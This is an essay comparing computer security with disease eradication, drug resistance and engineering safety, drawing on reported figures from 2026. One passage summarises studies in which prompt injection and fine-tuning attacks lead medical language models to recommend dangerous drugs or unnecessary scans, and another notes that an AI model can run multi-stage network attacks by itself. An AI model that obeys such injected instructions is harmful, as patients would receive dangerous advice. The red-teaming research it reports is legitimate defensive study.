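Mozilla could reply that this supports its case, since the hard flaws are now being found too. But the same mistake is possible again. If Mythos stops finding flaws in Firefox, either none are left or the model has reached its limit. It would be better evidence if a stronger model, or a quite different method, searched the same code and found almost nothing.

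### Finding the same flaw twice

A fix hurts attackers only if they knew about the flaw or would have found it. Suppose an attacker secretly knows 10 of the 1,000 flaws in the example, and the developers fix 200 in a year. If the developers find flaws at random, the attacker will lose about 2 of the 10, or one for every 100 fixes. If both sides search in the same places, so that each of the 10 has an 80% chance of being fixed, the attacker will lose about 8, or one for every 25 fixes. Even then, if those chances are independent, the probability that the attacker loses all 10 is only 11%.

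Real attackers seldom let researchers inspect their collections of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, studied one such collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after its discovery. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, and 40% over all 14 years.

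Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low yearly figure. Flaws may be dense, so that two searchers rarely hit the same one, or they may just be hard to find. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimate is

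N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

If two teams each find 100 flaws and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 1,000. If 50 are the same, it is 200. But this estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both teams mostly find the easy flaws, they will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The reverse happens if they use different methods. Ablon and Bogart suspect that private attackers and public researchers use different methods, so the low overlap they found doesn't show whether flaws are sparse or dense.

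The figure may also be unrepresentative. The blogger hboeck objected that companies with such collections can choose to share the data only when the result suits them. A count of flaws that outsiders disclosed also leaves out any that a rival attacker found and kept secret. Using a different dataset, Herr, Schneier and Morris found in *Taking Stock* (2017) that 12.7% of flaws had more than one discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017.

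Overlap matters so much because publishing a fix also helps attackers, who learn that the flaw exists and can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Rescorla turned this into a condition. Let p be the probability that attackers would find the flaw for themselves, C_priv the damage they would do with it in secret, and C_pub the damage they would do after it became public. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

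p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

At a p of 12.7%, finding and disclosing flaws would be worthwhile only if secret attacks did nearly seven times as much damage as attacks after publication. Rescorla thought secret attacks usually did less damage, and concluded that the evidence did not show the effort was worthwhile. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that in his experience people tended to find the same bugs, and Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

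AI could change both sides of this calculation. If attackers run models like the ones defenders use, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so p rises and keeping quiet protects nobody. If updates install themselves within hours, C_pub falls. Together, these changes would make Mozilla's case for searching much stronger than it would have been in 2004. The risk is that attackers find the flaws first. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos can also carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself.

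### The surge of 2026

Software makers and researchers record publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's entries passed 100,000 in November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic's programme accounted for only 442 entries, about 0.5% of the total.

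Microsoft's monthly fixes rose even faster. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Microsoft averaged about 100 fixes a month before June, then issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports that the October batch exceeded the 1,261 fixes Microsoft issued in all of 2020, its previous record year.

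These figures mostly reflect how hard people are looking for flaws. They don't show that software has got worse, and every flaw that someone finds and fixes leaves one fewer. Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. That would be consistent with a finite number of flaws, but the figures would also level off if the tools had found every flaw they could detect, even if others remained.

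Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. They had already exploited three of Microsoft's September flaws and one of October's when the fixes came out. According to Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, VulnCheck puts the exploited share of all flaws at a steady 1.4% or so, and in July it put the share for flaws discovered by AI at 1%. But the number of published flaws has doubled, so at 1.4% the exploited total would rise from roughly 670 in 2025 to 1,400 by mid-November 2026.

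Other counts show smaller rises. Talos found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% while published flaws rose 105%. Greig (2026) reported for the news site The Record that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The lists differ in what they include, but they all show that attackers were exploiting more flaws in 2026 than the year before, even as defenders fixed far more.

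Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. They suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI work out what a patch repaired, by comparing the program before and after it, than to discover a new flaw. Defenders then have more fixes to install and less time for each. Krebs reports warnings that Microsoft's huge batches of patches are putting extra strain on companies' security teams.

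Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders if they can patch the flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Some of his readers were less sure. One argued that nobody gets correct software by writing incorrect software and then fixing the bugs, and that programmers should design programs to be correct and prove that they are. Another asked whether Mozilla was changing how it wrote code to prevent similar flaws.

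## Medicine: eradication, resistance and attacks on medical systems

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and nobody has caught it since 1978. The vaccination campaign worked so completely that countries stopped vaccinating against it routinely. Most campaigns against diseases have achieved less, and public health experts use separate terms for different degrees of success.

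### Control, elimination and eradication

Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out definitions from a 1997 workshop of specialists. The examples in the table are his.

| Term | What people have achieved | Must they keep up the measures? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The disease is down to a level that is acceptable locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
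| Elimination of disease | No cases of the disease in a defined area | Yes | Tetanus in newborn babies |
| Elimination of infection | No infections with the microbe in a defined area | Yes | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere in the world, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The microbe no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No | None |

Tetanus shows why the disease and the infection need separate entries. No campaign will remove the bacterium from soil, where it lives. But if mothers are vaccinated and midwives use clean instruments, a country can have no tetanus in newborns even though its soil contains as much of the bacterium as before.

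By these definitions, the best successes in computer security are eliminations. Programmers can't retire parameterised queries the way doctors retired the smallpox vaccine.

Even specialists use "elimination" in more than one sense. The Carter Center, an American charity that fights neglected diseases, also lists a looser sense, in which a disease is no longer "a public health problem". For leprosy, that meant fewer than one case per 10,000 people, so a country of 100 million could have nearly 10,000 cases and still announce that it had eliminated the disease. A year after the workshop, a conference group proposed replacing the word with "regional eradication". The CDC, the US public health agency, published the proposal.

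### Why smallpox and rinderpest are gone

Dowdle gives three main signs that people could eradicate a disease: an effective way to interrupt its spread, practical tests that detect infections which could spread, and a microbe that depends on humans because it cannot live in other animals or multiply in the environment. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) gives influenza, which also infects other species, and tetanus as diseases that lack the third sign.

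Smallpox met all three criteria. It infected only humans, and survivors did not remain carriers. Nearly every case produced an unmistakable rash, so health workers could find patients by showing villagers a photograph. One dose of the vaccine gave long protection and left a scar that showed who had received it, and the freeze-dried vaccine withstood heat well.

Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed cattle and buffalo, is the only other disease people have eradicated. The last known outbreak was in 2001, and international agencies declared the virus gone in 2011. It also infected wild animals such as wildebeest, but did not persist in them once cattle were free of it, so vaccinating cattle was enough. Outbreaks were usually severe and hard to miss, and one dose of vaccine protected an animal for life.

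Neither campaign had to protect every individual. Suppose each person with a disease infects R₀ others, on average, when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix at random, v of those contacts come to nothing, and each case produces only R₀(1 − v) new ones. The disease dies out if that number is below 1, which requires

v > 1 − 1/R₀.

The herd-immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune to stop a disease from spreading widely. It equals 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For smallpox, R₀ was around 5, so the threshold was about 80%. If 90% of people are immune, each case leads to only half a case on average, so an outbreak that starts with 100 cases produces about 50 more, then 25, and about 200 in all before it ends. Vaccines sometimes fail, so more people must be vaccinated than need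 to be immune. If the vaccine works in 95% of people, vaccinating 85% of the population makes about 81% immune, just above the threshold.

People don't mix at random, and one unvaccinated village can keep a disease going in a country whose vaccination rate is well above the threshold. Smallpox teams therefore also searched for cases and vaccinated everyone around each one. Measles is harder to eradicate because its R₀, often put at about 15, raises the threshold to 93%. In the 2000s, a chapter of Disease Control Priorities, a handbook on global health, concluded that the intensive effort required made eradicating measles unlikely for the time being.

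The smallpox virus still exists in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The remaining danger is that someone might release it, by accident or on purpose.

### Polio and malaria in 2026

Polio has come very close to eradication. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus are gone, and Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025, compared with an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). Pakistan and Afghanistan are the only countries where the wild virus still circulates continuously.

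The last polio cases have been hard to eliminate. *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (Herriman, 2026) reports 52 wild cases worldwide in 2025. Afghanistan alone had 42 in 2026 by late October, twice its total for all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan reached ten in November (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026*, 2026), so the two countries together had matched the 2025 worldwide total with weeks of the year left. Afghan officials attribute the rise in Afghanistan to the many refugees returning from Pakistan.

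Like smallpox, polio needs human hosts to survive, but only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. At that rate, 52 cases mean about 10,000 infections, nearly all in people who don't know they are spreading the virus. Children need several doses of vaccine, and Pakistan's December campaign aimed to reach more than 45 million children. The oral vaccine can also cause outbreaks, because it contains a weakened live virus that sometimes regains the ability to paralyse as it spreads among unvaccinated people.

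Malaria is much further from eradication. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 287 million cases and 634,000 deaths in 2025, up 9 million and about 6,000 from the year before (Santhosh, 2026, *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says*). Over ten years, cases per 1,000 people at risk rose from 59 to 64.2. Even so, elimination is possible in many places. The WHO has certified 47 countries and one territory as free of malaria, including Georgia, Suriname and East Timor in 2025.

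Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from person to person, many infected people have no symptoms, and neither past infection nor the available vaccines give complete or lasting protection. Drugs and insecticides also lose their effect as parasites and mosquitoes evolve resistance. An earlier attempt to eradicate it failed, as did campaigns against yellow fever and yaws. Dowdle nevertheless believed that the right tools could in theory eradicate any infectious disease, and that diseases nobody can eradicate now may become eradicable. He also warned that a campaign can take money and staff from other health problems, and that failure is very costly.

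### The arithmetic of two drugs

The smallpox virus never evolved resistance to the vaccine. Resistance to drugs is more common, partly because doctors usually give them when the patient already carries an enormous number of microbes. In the 1940s, doctors began treating tuberculosis with streptomycin, the first drug that worked well against it. Many patients improved for a few months and then relapsed with bacteria that the drug no longer killed.

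A person with advanced tuberculosis of the lungs may carry about a billion of the bacteria. By chance mutation, roughly one in a million resists the drug isoniazid, and roughly one in 100 million resists rifampicin. These are round numbers, and they vary between strains. If a share p of the bacteria resists a treatment and the patient carries N of them, the chance that at least one resists it is

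1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the two kinds of resistance arise independently, the share that resists both drugs is the product of the two shares, or one in 100 trillion.

| Treatment | Share of bacteria that resist it | Expected number among a billion | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid alone | 1 in 10⁶ | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| Rifampicin alone | 1 in 10⁸ | 10 | 99.995% |
| Both together | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

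Either drug alone will almost certainly leave some bacteria alive, and these then multiply. Giving the two drugs together, without improving either one, should leave bacteria that resist both in only one patient in 100,000.

The multiplication fails if the drugs don't act at the same time. Suppose a clinic runs out of rifampicin and the patient takes isoniazid alone for a while. The 1,000 bacteria that resist isoniazid survive, and after 20 doublings there are a billion again. All of them now resist isoniazid, and about ten also resist rifampicin. If the patient then resumes both drugs, those ten can survive. A patient who catches a resistant strain from someone else starts treatment in the same position.

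The calculation also fails if one mutation makes the bacterium resistant to two drugs. Some mutations protect it against both isoniazid and a related drug, ethionamide, so the chance of resisting both is far higher than the product of the separate chances. Standard treatment therefore starts with four drugs that work in different ways and lasts about six months. In many places a health worker watches the patient swallow the pills.

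Even so, the WHO estimates that about 400,000 people a year fall ill with tuberculosis that resists rifampicin. Resistance in bacteria of all kinds directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and contributed to 4.71 million, according to a 2024 study in *The Lancet* by the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project.

### Microbes and human attackers

Mutations in bacteria arise whether or not they help against a drug, and the drug then kills the bacteria that lack the right one. If resistance takes three mutations and the first two are useless alone, evolution may take a very long time to produce all three. A human attacker can plan a three-step attack in advance by studying the defence. Many bacteria pass resistance genes to each other, but an attacker can publish a method that thousands of strangers use the same day.

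A microbe persists only if each infection leads, on average, to at least one more, whereas a thief who copies a hospital's patient records needs to get in only once. The hospital can't undo the theft by blocking later attempts.

The herd-immunity threshold carries over to only some attacks. It applies fairly well to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. If each infected machine would otherwise infect five others, and the worm picks its targets at random, protecting more than 80% of machines will make the outbreak die out. The threshold doesn't help against an attacker who looks for the unprotected machines and chooses the most valuable one.

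Engineers who layer defences rely on the same multiplication as doctors who combine drugs, and it can fail in the same way. Suppose a vault has two locks with 51,200 combinations each. If a thief learns nothing until both are right, there are about 2.6 billion pairs to try. If each lock clicks when its own combination is right, the thief can open them one at a time in at most 102,400 tries. The second lock then adds to the work instead of multiplying it, as the second drug does when a patient takes the two in turn. A human attacker will look for a way to test each layer separately, or for one method that gets past them all.

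Detection matters in defending against attacks, as it does in eradicating disease. Smallpox teams could find nearly every infection, whereas polio spreads for months before anyone is paralysed. Defenders need to detect successful attacks to know whether they have stopped.

Human attackers are easier to counter than microbes in one respect, because they can be deterred. Police can arrest them, and a company can ban their accounts or pay them to report flaws instead of exploiting them.

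### Attacks on medical AI

Medicine also has human attackers, and many of them want money. US doctors and hospitals are often paid according to the codes they record for diagnoses and procedures, and some choose the codes that pay best. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) compared this to an adversarial attack on the insurers' payment software in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They expected insurers to start asking for an AI system's assessment before paying, which would give people a reason to fool the AI.

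To test whether this was feasible, they trained three image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories), one each for eye damage from diabetes, collapsed lungs and melanoma, a skin cancer. On ordinary images, the classifiers were right 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% of the time, respectively. They then altered the images too slightly for a person to notice. With full access to the classifiers, they reduced the accuracy of all three to zero. When they had no access to the target classifier and designed the changes on a separately trained copy, accuracy fell to 0.01% for eyes, 15.1% for lungs and 37.9% for skin.

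A second attack added a visible patch that worked on any image. Accuracy fell below 1% when the attacker had full access to the model and below 10% otherwise. Patches cut from real images of the diagnosis the attacker wanted left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the image doesn't fully explain the larger drops.

To illustrate the motive, the team cited a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm each diagnosis, a doctor like that could alter borderline images. Experts often disagree about such cases, so a human reviewer would be unlikely to notice. Insurers could also alter images to avoid paying for surgery.

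One proposed defence was for the camera to store a hash, a short fingerprint of the image file, as soon as it takes the picture. Any later change to the file would produce a different hash. If the camera can be trusted and nobody can alter the stored hash, this comes close to eliminating one class of attack, undetected changes made after the picture is taken. But somebody could still stick a patch on the lens, and the camera would then store a valid hash of an altered image.

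*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, brought the subject to a wider audience. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) at Harvard, where two of the team worked, noted that such attacks had not yet had much effect outside laboratories.

Image classifiers were still fragile years later. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites experiments in which tiny changes to images reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. Training a model on altered images helps, according to the review, but rarely restores its original performance and often makes it less accurate overall. Many newer systems share a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to different tasks. A weakness in a shared model could affect every hospital system built on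 it, much as one mutation can cause resistance to two drugs. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, also from 2026, concerns attacks that carry over between foundation models.

Attackers can also target language models that give medical advice. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection in simulated conversations with patients. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials and in 91.7% of the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, during pregnancy. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) used real patient records. Under attack, GPT-4 recommended a vaccine in 3.98% of cases, down from 100%, and a dangerous combination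 of drugs in 80.6%, up from 0.5%. It recommended MRI scans in 88.6% of cases, up from 24.9%, which would benefit a clinic that charges for each scan.

GPT-4 is old by late 2026 standards, so those figures are a poor guide to current models. But *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a 2026 comparison, found substantial weaknesses in the safeguards of all seven models it tested. All these results come from experiments, which show what an attacker could do but give little evidence of how often anyone tries.

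### The legal standard for medical devices

Attacks on ordinary hospital computers are already common enough to disrupt care. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cites a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere. Congress responded to the wider problem with a law that took effect in March 2023 and covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

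The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* requires the manufacturer to have processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure", but it does not require these devices to be free of flaws. The manufacturer must give the FDA a list of the software components and a plan for dealing with flaws found after the device is on sale. It must fix known unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

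The FDA has rejected complete elimination as a goal. Its guidance to manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), states that "no device is, or can be, completely secure". The agency also doesn't think anyone can calculate the probability of an attack from past incidents, as engineers do for the failure of parts that wear out. It asks manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit each flaw, and to assume the worst case unless they can justify a milder assumption. They should also assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network. The FDA expects any flaw that a hired tester can exploit to become easier for attackers to exploit as the device ages.

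The guidance is stricter about flaws on the US government's list of exploited flaws. The FDA wants manufacturers to eliminate these from their devices by design, but the list is finite and manufacturers can check it.

"Reasonable" leaves a lot to judgement. A manufacturer could satisfy the law and still sell a device that somebody breaks into the next day, and the break-in alone would not prove that its processes were inadequate. But a rule that banned every device with a flaw would also take away devices that keep people alive. The FDA faced this choice before the law existed. In 2019, according to its *Cybersecurity* page, it advised patients with certain vulnerable insulin pumps to switch to better-protected models. Three months earlier, it had announced flaws in the wireless system of some implanted heart devices but recommended that patients keep using them. Replacing those devices requires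 surgery.

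## Engineering: accidents, layers and the limits of testing

Like the FDA, regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have to decide how much risk to accept. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether good design and management can prevent every serious accident in such systems. Attackers make the question harder, because the usual ways of measuring safety assume that nobody is trying to cause a failure.

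### Perrow's argument

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the accident and developed its argument in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

Perrow starts from the premise that parts of any system will sometimes fail. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), he lists among the causes faulty designs, components and procedures, operators' mistakes, and unexpected conditions in the environment.

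He then adds two properties that some systems have. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in unplanned ways, so two small failures may combine into a problem that no designer foresaw and no operator understands in time. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects many others. If a system has both properties, failures will sometimes combine and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow calls the result a normal accident because the possibility is built into the system, though such accidents may be very rare.

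Perrow's final premise is that adding safeguards makes a system more complex and creates new ways for it to fail. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

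Perrow concludes that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents whatever people do, and that some of these systems are too dangerous to exist. Collins writes in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents* that Perrow would ban nuclear power and nuclear weapons but keep improving systems that are more useful or less dangerous, accepting that they will sometimes fail.

*How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of patient safety. Cook argues that complex systems always contain flaws that are harmless separately but can together cause a catastrophe. The flaws keep changing as staff and technology change, so the exact combination behind the last accident was very unlikely to recur anyway, and a rule that would have prevented it does little good. Cook thinks it is impossible to eliminate the potential for catastrophe, but he also stresses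 that the defences usually work, largely because staff keep adapting to problems.

Whether an accident is "inevitable" can depend on whether we consider one plant or many. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Over 40 years, its chance of having one is about 0.4%. If 400 such reactors run for 40 years, the chance of at least one accident among them is about 80%, though nearly every reactor will finish its life without one.

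Perrow's premise about safeguards is the easiest to dispute. Dulac and colleagues object that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a safe one, remove unnecessary parts or loosen the connections between parts, and these changes often make a system simpler. Perrow himself recommended a similar remedy in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), building systems from modules so that a failure in one doesn't bring down the rest.

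His theory is also hard to test. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. The abstract of his 2011 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used Fukushima to illustrate the disasters that normal accidents cause. But in 2012 he wrote that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because a normal accident happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. Fukushima's owner had ignored tsunami warnings. Investigators nearly always find some mismanagement after a disaster, so almost any accident could fall outside the theory, and a long safe record can't refute it either.

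### Organisations that rarely fail

While Perrow studied accidents, other researchers looked for organisations that seemed to avoid them. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. On the carriers, crews launched and landed jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Almost all of each ship's crew changed every 40 months or so, yet the crews' devotion to making no errors was "almost matched by performance".

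Rochlin and colleagues give much of the credit to constant training, in which nearly everyone aboard is both a teacher and a student. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt flight operations, and must do so if they see danger, without fear of punishment for being wrong. When one carrier cut two weeks from its preparation to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment were visibly higher.

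These observations show that people can run difficult operations with few disasters, and that training and authority matter, but not that such organisations escape Perrow's argument. Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. They also note that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the units in the original research were not necessarily representative of their organisations.

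In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blamed failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the army and the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control. The board's chair said that system flaws had "aligned", according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C* (2026). This fits Cook's description of small failures combining, though the poor oversight might mean the collision was not a normal accident by Perrow's 2012 definition.

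Across commercial aviation as a whole, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. The fatal accident rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

This is a great success for hardening, but airlines are still far from IATA's goal of zero accidents. At the recent rate, 38.7 million flights a year produce about seven fatal accidents. If accidents are independent, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 1,000. Airlines would have to cut the rate tenfold to make that chance even.

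Perrow's case histories show how small failures can become a disaster. He chose them because they were accidents, so they can't show how often this happens. Airline records do give an accident rate, which has fallen a long way without reaching zero. Neither kind of evidence settles whether a particular system could be made completely safe.

### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Designers of a new system have no accident record to rely on, so they test it. Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, we set this chance to 5%:

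(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large n, the solution is

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if a system passes n random trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

Aircraft software has to be far more reliable than that. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered targets as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to support a claim that software meets that target. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and any change to the software would mean starting again.

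Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could take a shortcut by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on only 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Finding the last bug would take about another 340,000 years.

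The difficulty is less severe for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day in use, and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, they could expect testing to take about 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second.

Aircraft software may still be reliable, but testing could not demonstrate that a program was perfect even if it was. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. For higher levels, engineers have to rely on other arguments, such as the mathematical proof for seL4.

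### Attackers choose the inputs

Even a correct failure rate applies only to inputs like those used to measure it. Butler and Finelli point out that software fails when an input exposes a mistake in it, not because it wears out. Its failures look random only because such inputs arrive unpredictably.

Let D(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use, and let B be the set of inputs that make the program fail. The failure rate is then

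p = Σ D(x), summed over every x in B.

An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random from the distribution used to measure a system's failure rate, and needs only one input that makes the system fail, however low that rate is. Reducing the failure rate helps against an attacker only if it also makes such an input harder to find.

An input that causes a failure may not be very hard to find. Suppose an attacker has a copy of the program and tries 1,000 random inputs a second. If one input in a billion causes a failure, the search will take about 12 days on average. Somebody who studies the code may find one much sooner.

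Testing with attacks is better than testing with ordinary inputs, but the rule of three has the same limitation. If 3,000 attacks all fail, the 0.1% bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same source. An adaptive attacker will use a different source and may try repeatedly.

A probability of failure does hold against attackers if the defender supplies the randomness, as a bank manager does by picking a vault combination at random.

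Airline accident rates exclude attacks. IATA (2025) counted 244 deaths on board in accidents in 2024, but left out two aircraft brought down in conflict zones, with 43 deaths, because it classes such events as security matters. IATA also found that reports of GPS spoofing, in which false signals mislead an aircraft about its position, were 193% higher in 2025 than in 2023. Backup systems help pilots cope with spoofing, but an accident rate that excludes attacks can't be used to predict how many people will decide to interfere with aircraft next year.

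### Three layers that each stop 90%

Since no single defence is perfect, engineers use several. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks, and they fail independently, the share that gets through all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. The same multiplication makes combinations of drugs so effective against tuberculosis.

But suppose the layers have a weakness in common, so that a share c of attacks gets past all three. Each layer still stops 90% of attacks overall, and the layers fail independently against the rest. An attack without the shared advantage then gets past any one layer with probability

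q = (0.1 − c)/(1 − c),

and the total share that gets through is c + (1 − c)q³.

| Attacks that exploit the shared weakness | Attacks that get through all three layers | Compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | The same |
| 1% | 1.07% | 11 times as many |
| 5% | 5.01% | 50 times as many |
| 10% | 10% | 100 times as many |

Testing each layer separately would give the same result, 90%, in every row. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help. In the 5% row, it would reduce the share that gets through from 5.01% to just over 5%.

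An attacker who discovers the shared weakness will use it every time, and every attack will then get through. Attackers therefore look for correlated weaknesses, which let them solve one problem instead of three at once. Even a shared weakness that only one ordinary attack in a million would exploit is worth finding.

Shared weaknesses are common even when nobody is looking for them. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight from Miami because mechanics had left the seals off the new oil plugs in every engine. The space shuttle Challenger had two O-rings sealing the same joint, and the failure of one led to the failure of the other. Managers had approved the launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup. Scott Sagan's *Limits of safety* finds that redundant safety devices also often produce hidden common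 failures in organisations that manage nuclear weapons.

Software can have the same problem even when separate teams write each version. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers who never speak to each other may still make similar mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem.

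Redundant software can be much more reliable if its versions fail independently. Suppose three versions of a program control an aircraft by majority vote, and each runs once a second and fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as about 1%.

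Testing can't confirm that failures are independent at the levels aircraft need. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would still have a 92% chance of missing it. Defenders can instead look for anything the layers share, such as a supplier, a password or a type of input that causes errors in all of them. They can also choose layers that work in different ways. For example, a vault door and a limit on the cash inside are less likely to fail together than two doors from the same factory.

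### Deciding where to stop

Engineers who can't prove that a system is perfectly safe still need a rule for when to stop adding protection. The nuclear industry uses a design-basis threat, a description of the attackers a plant must withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version includes well-trained attackers willing to die, who may have help from an insider and may use automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs or cyber-attacks. The exact numbers are secret. Teams of mock attackers test each plant's guards at least once every three years.

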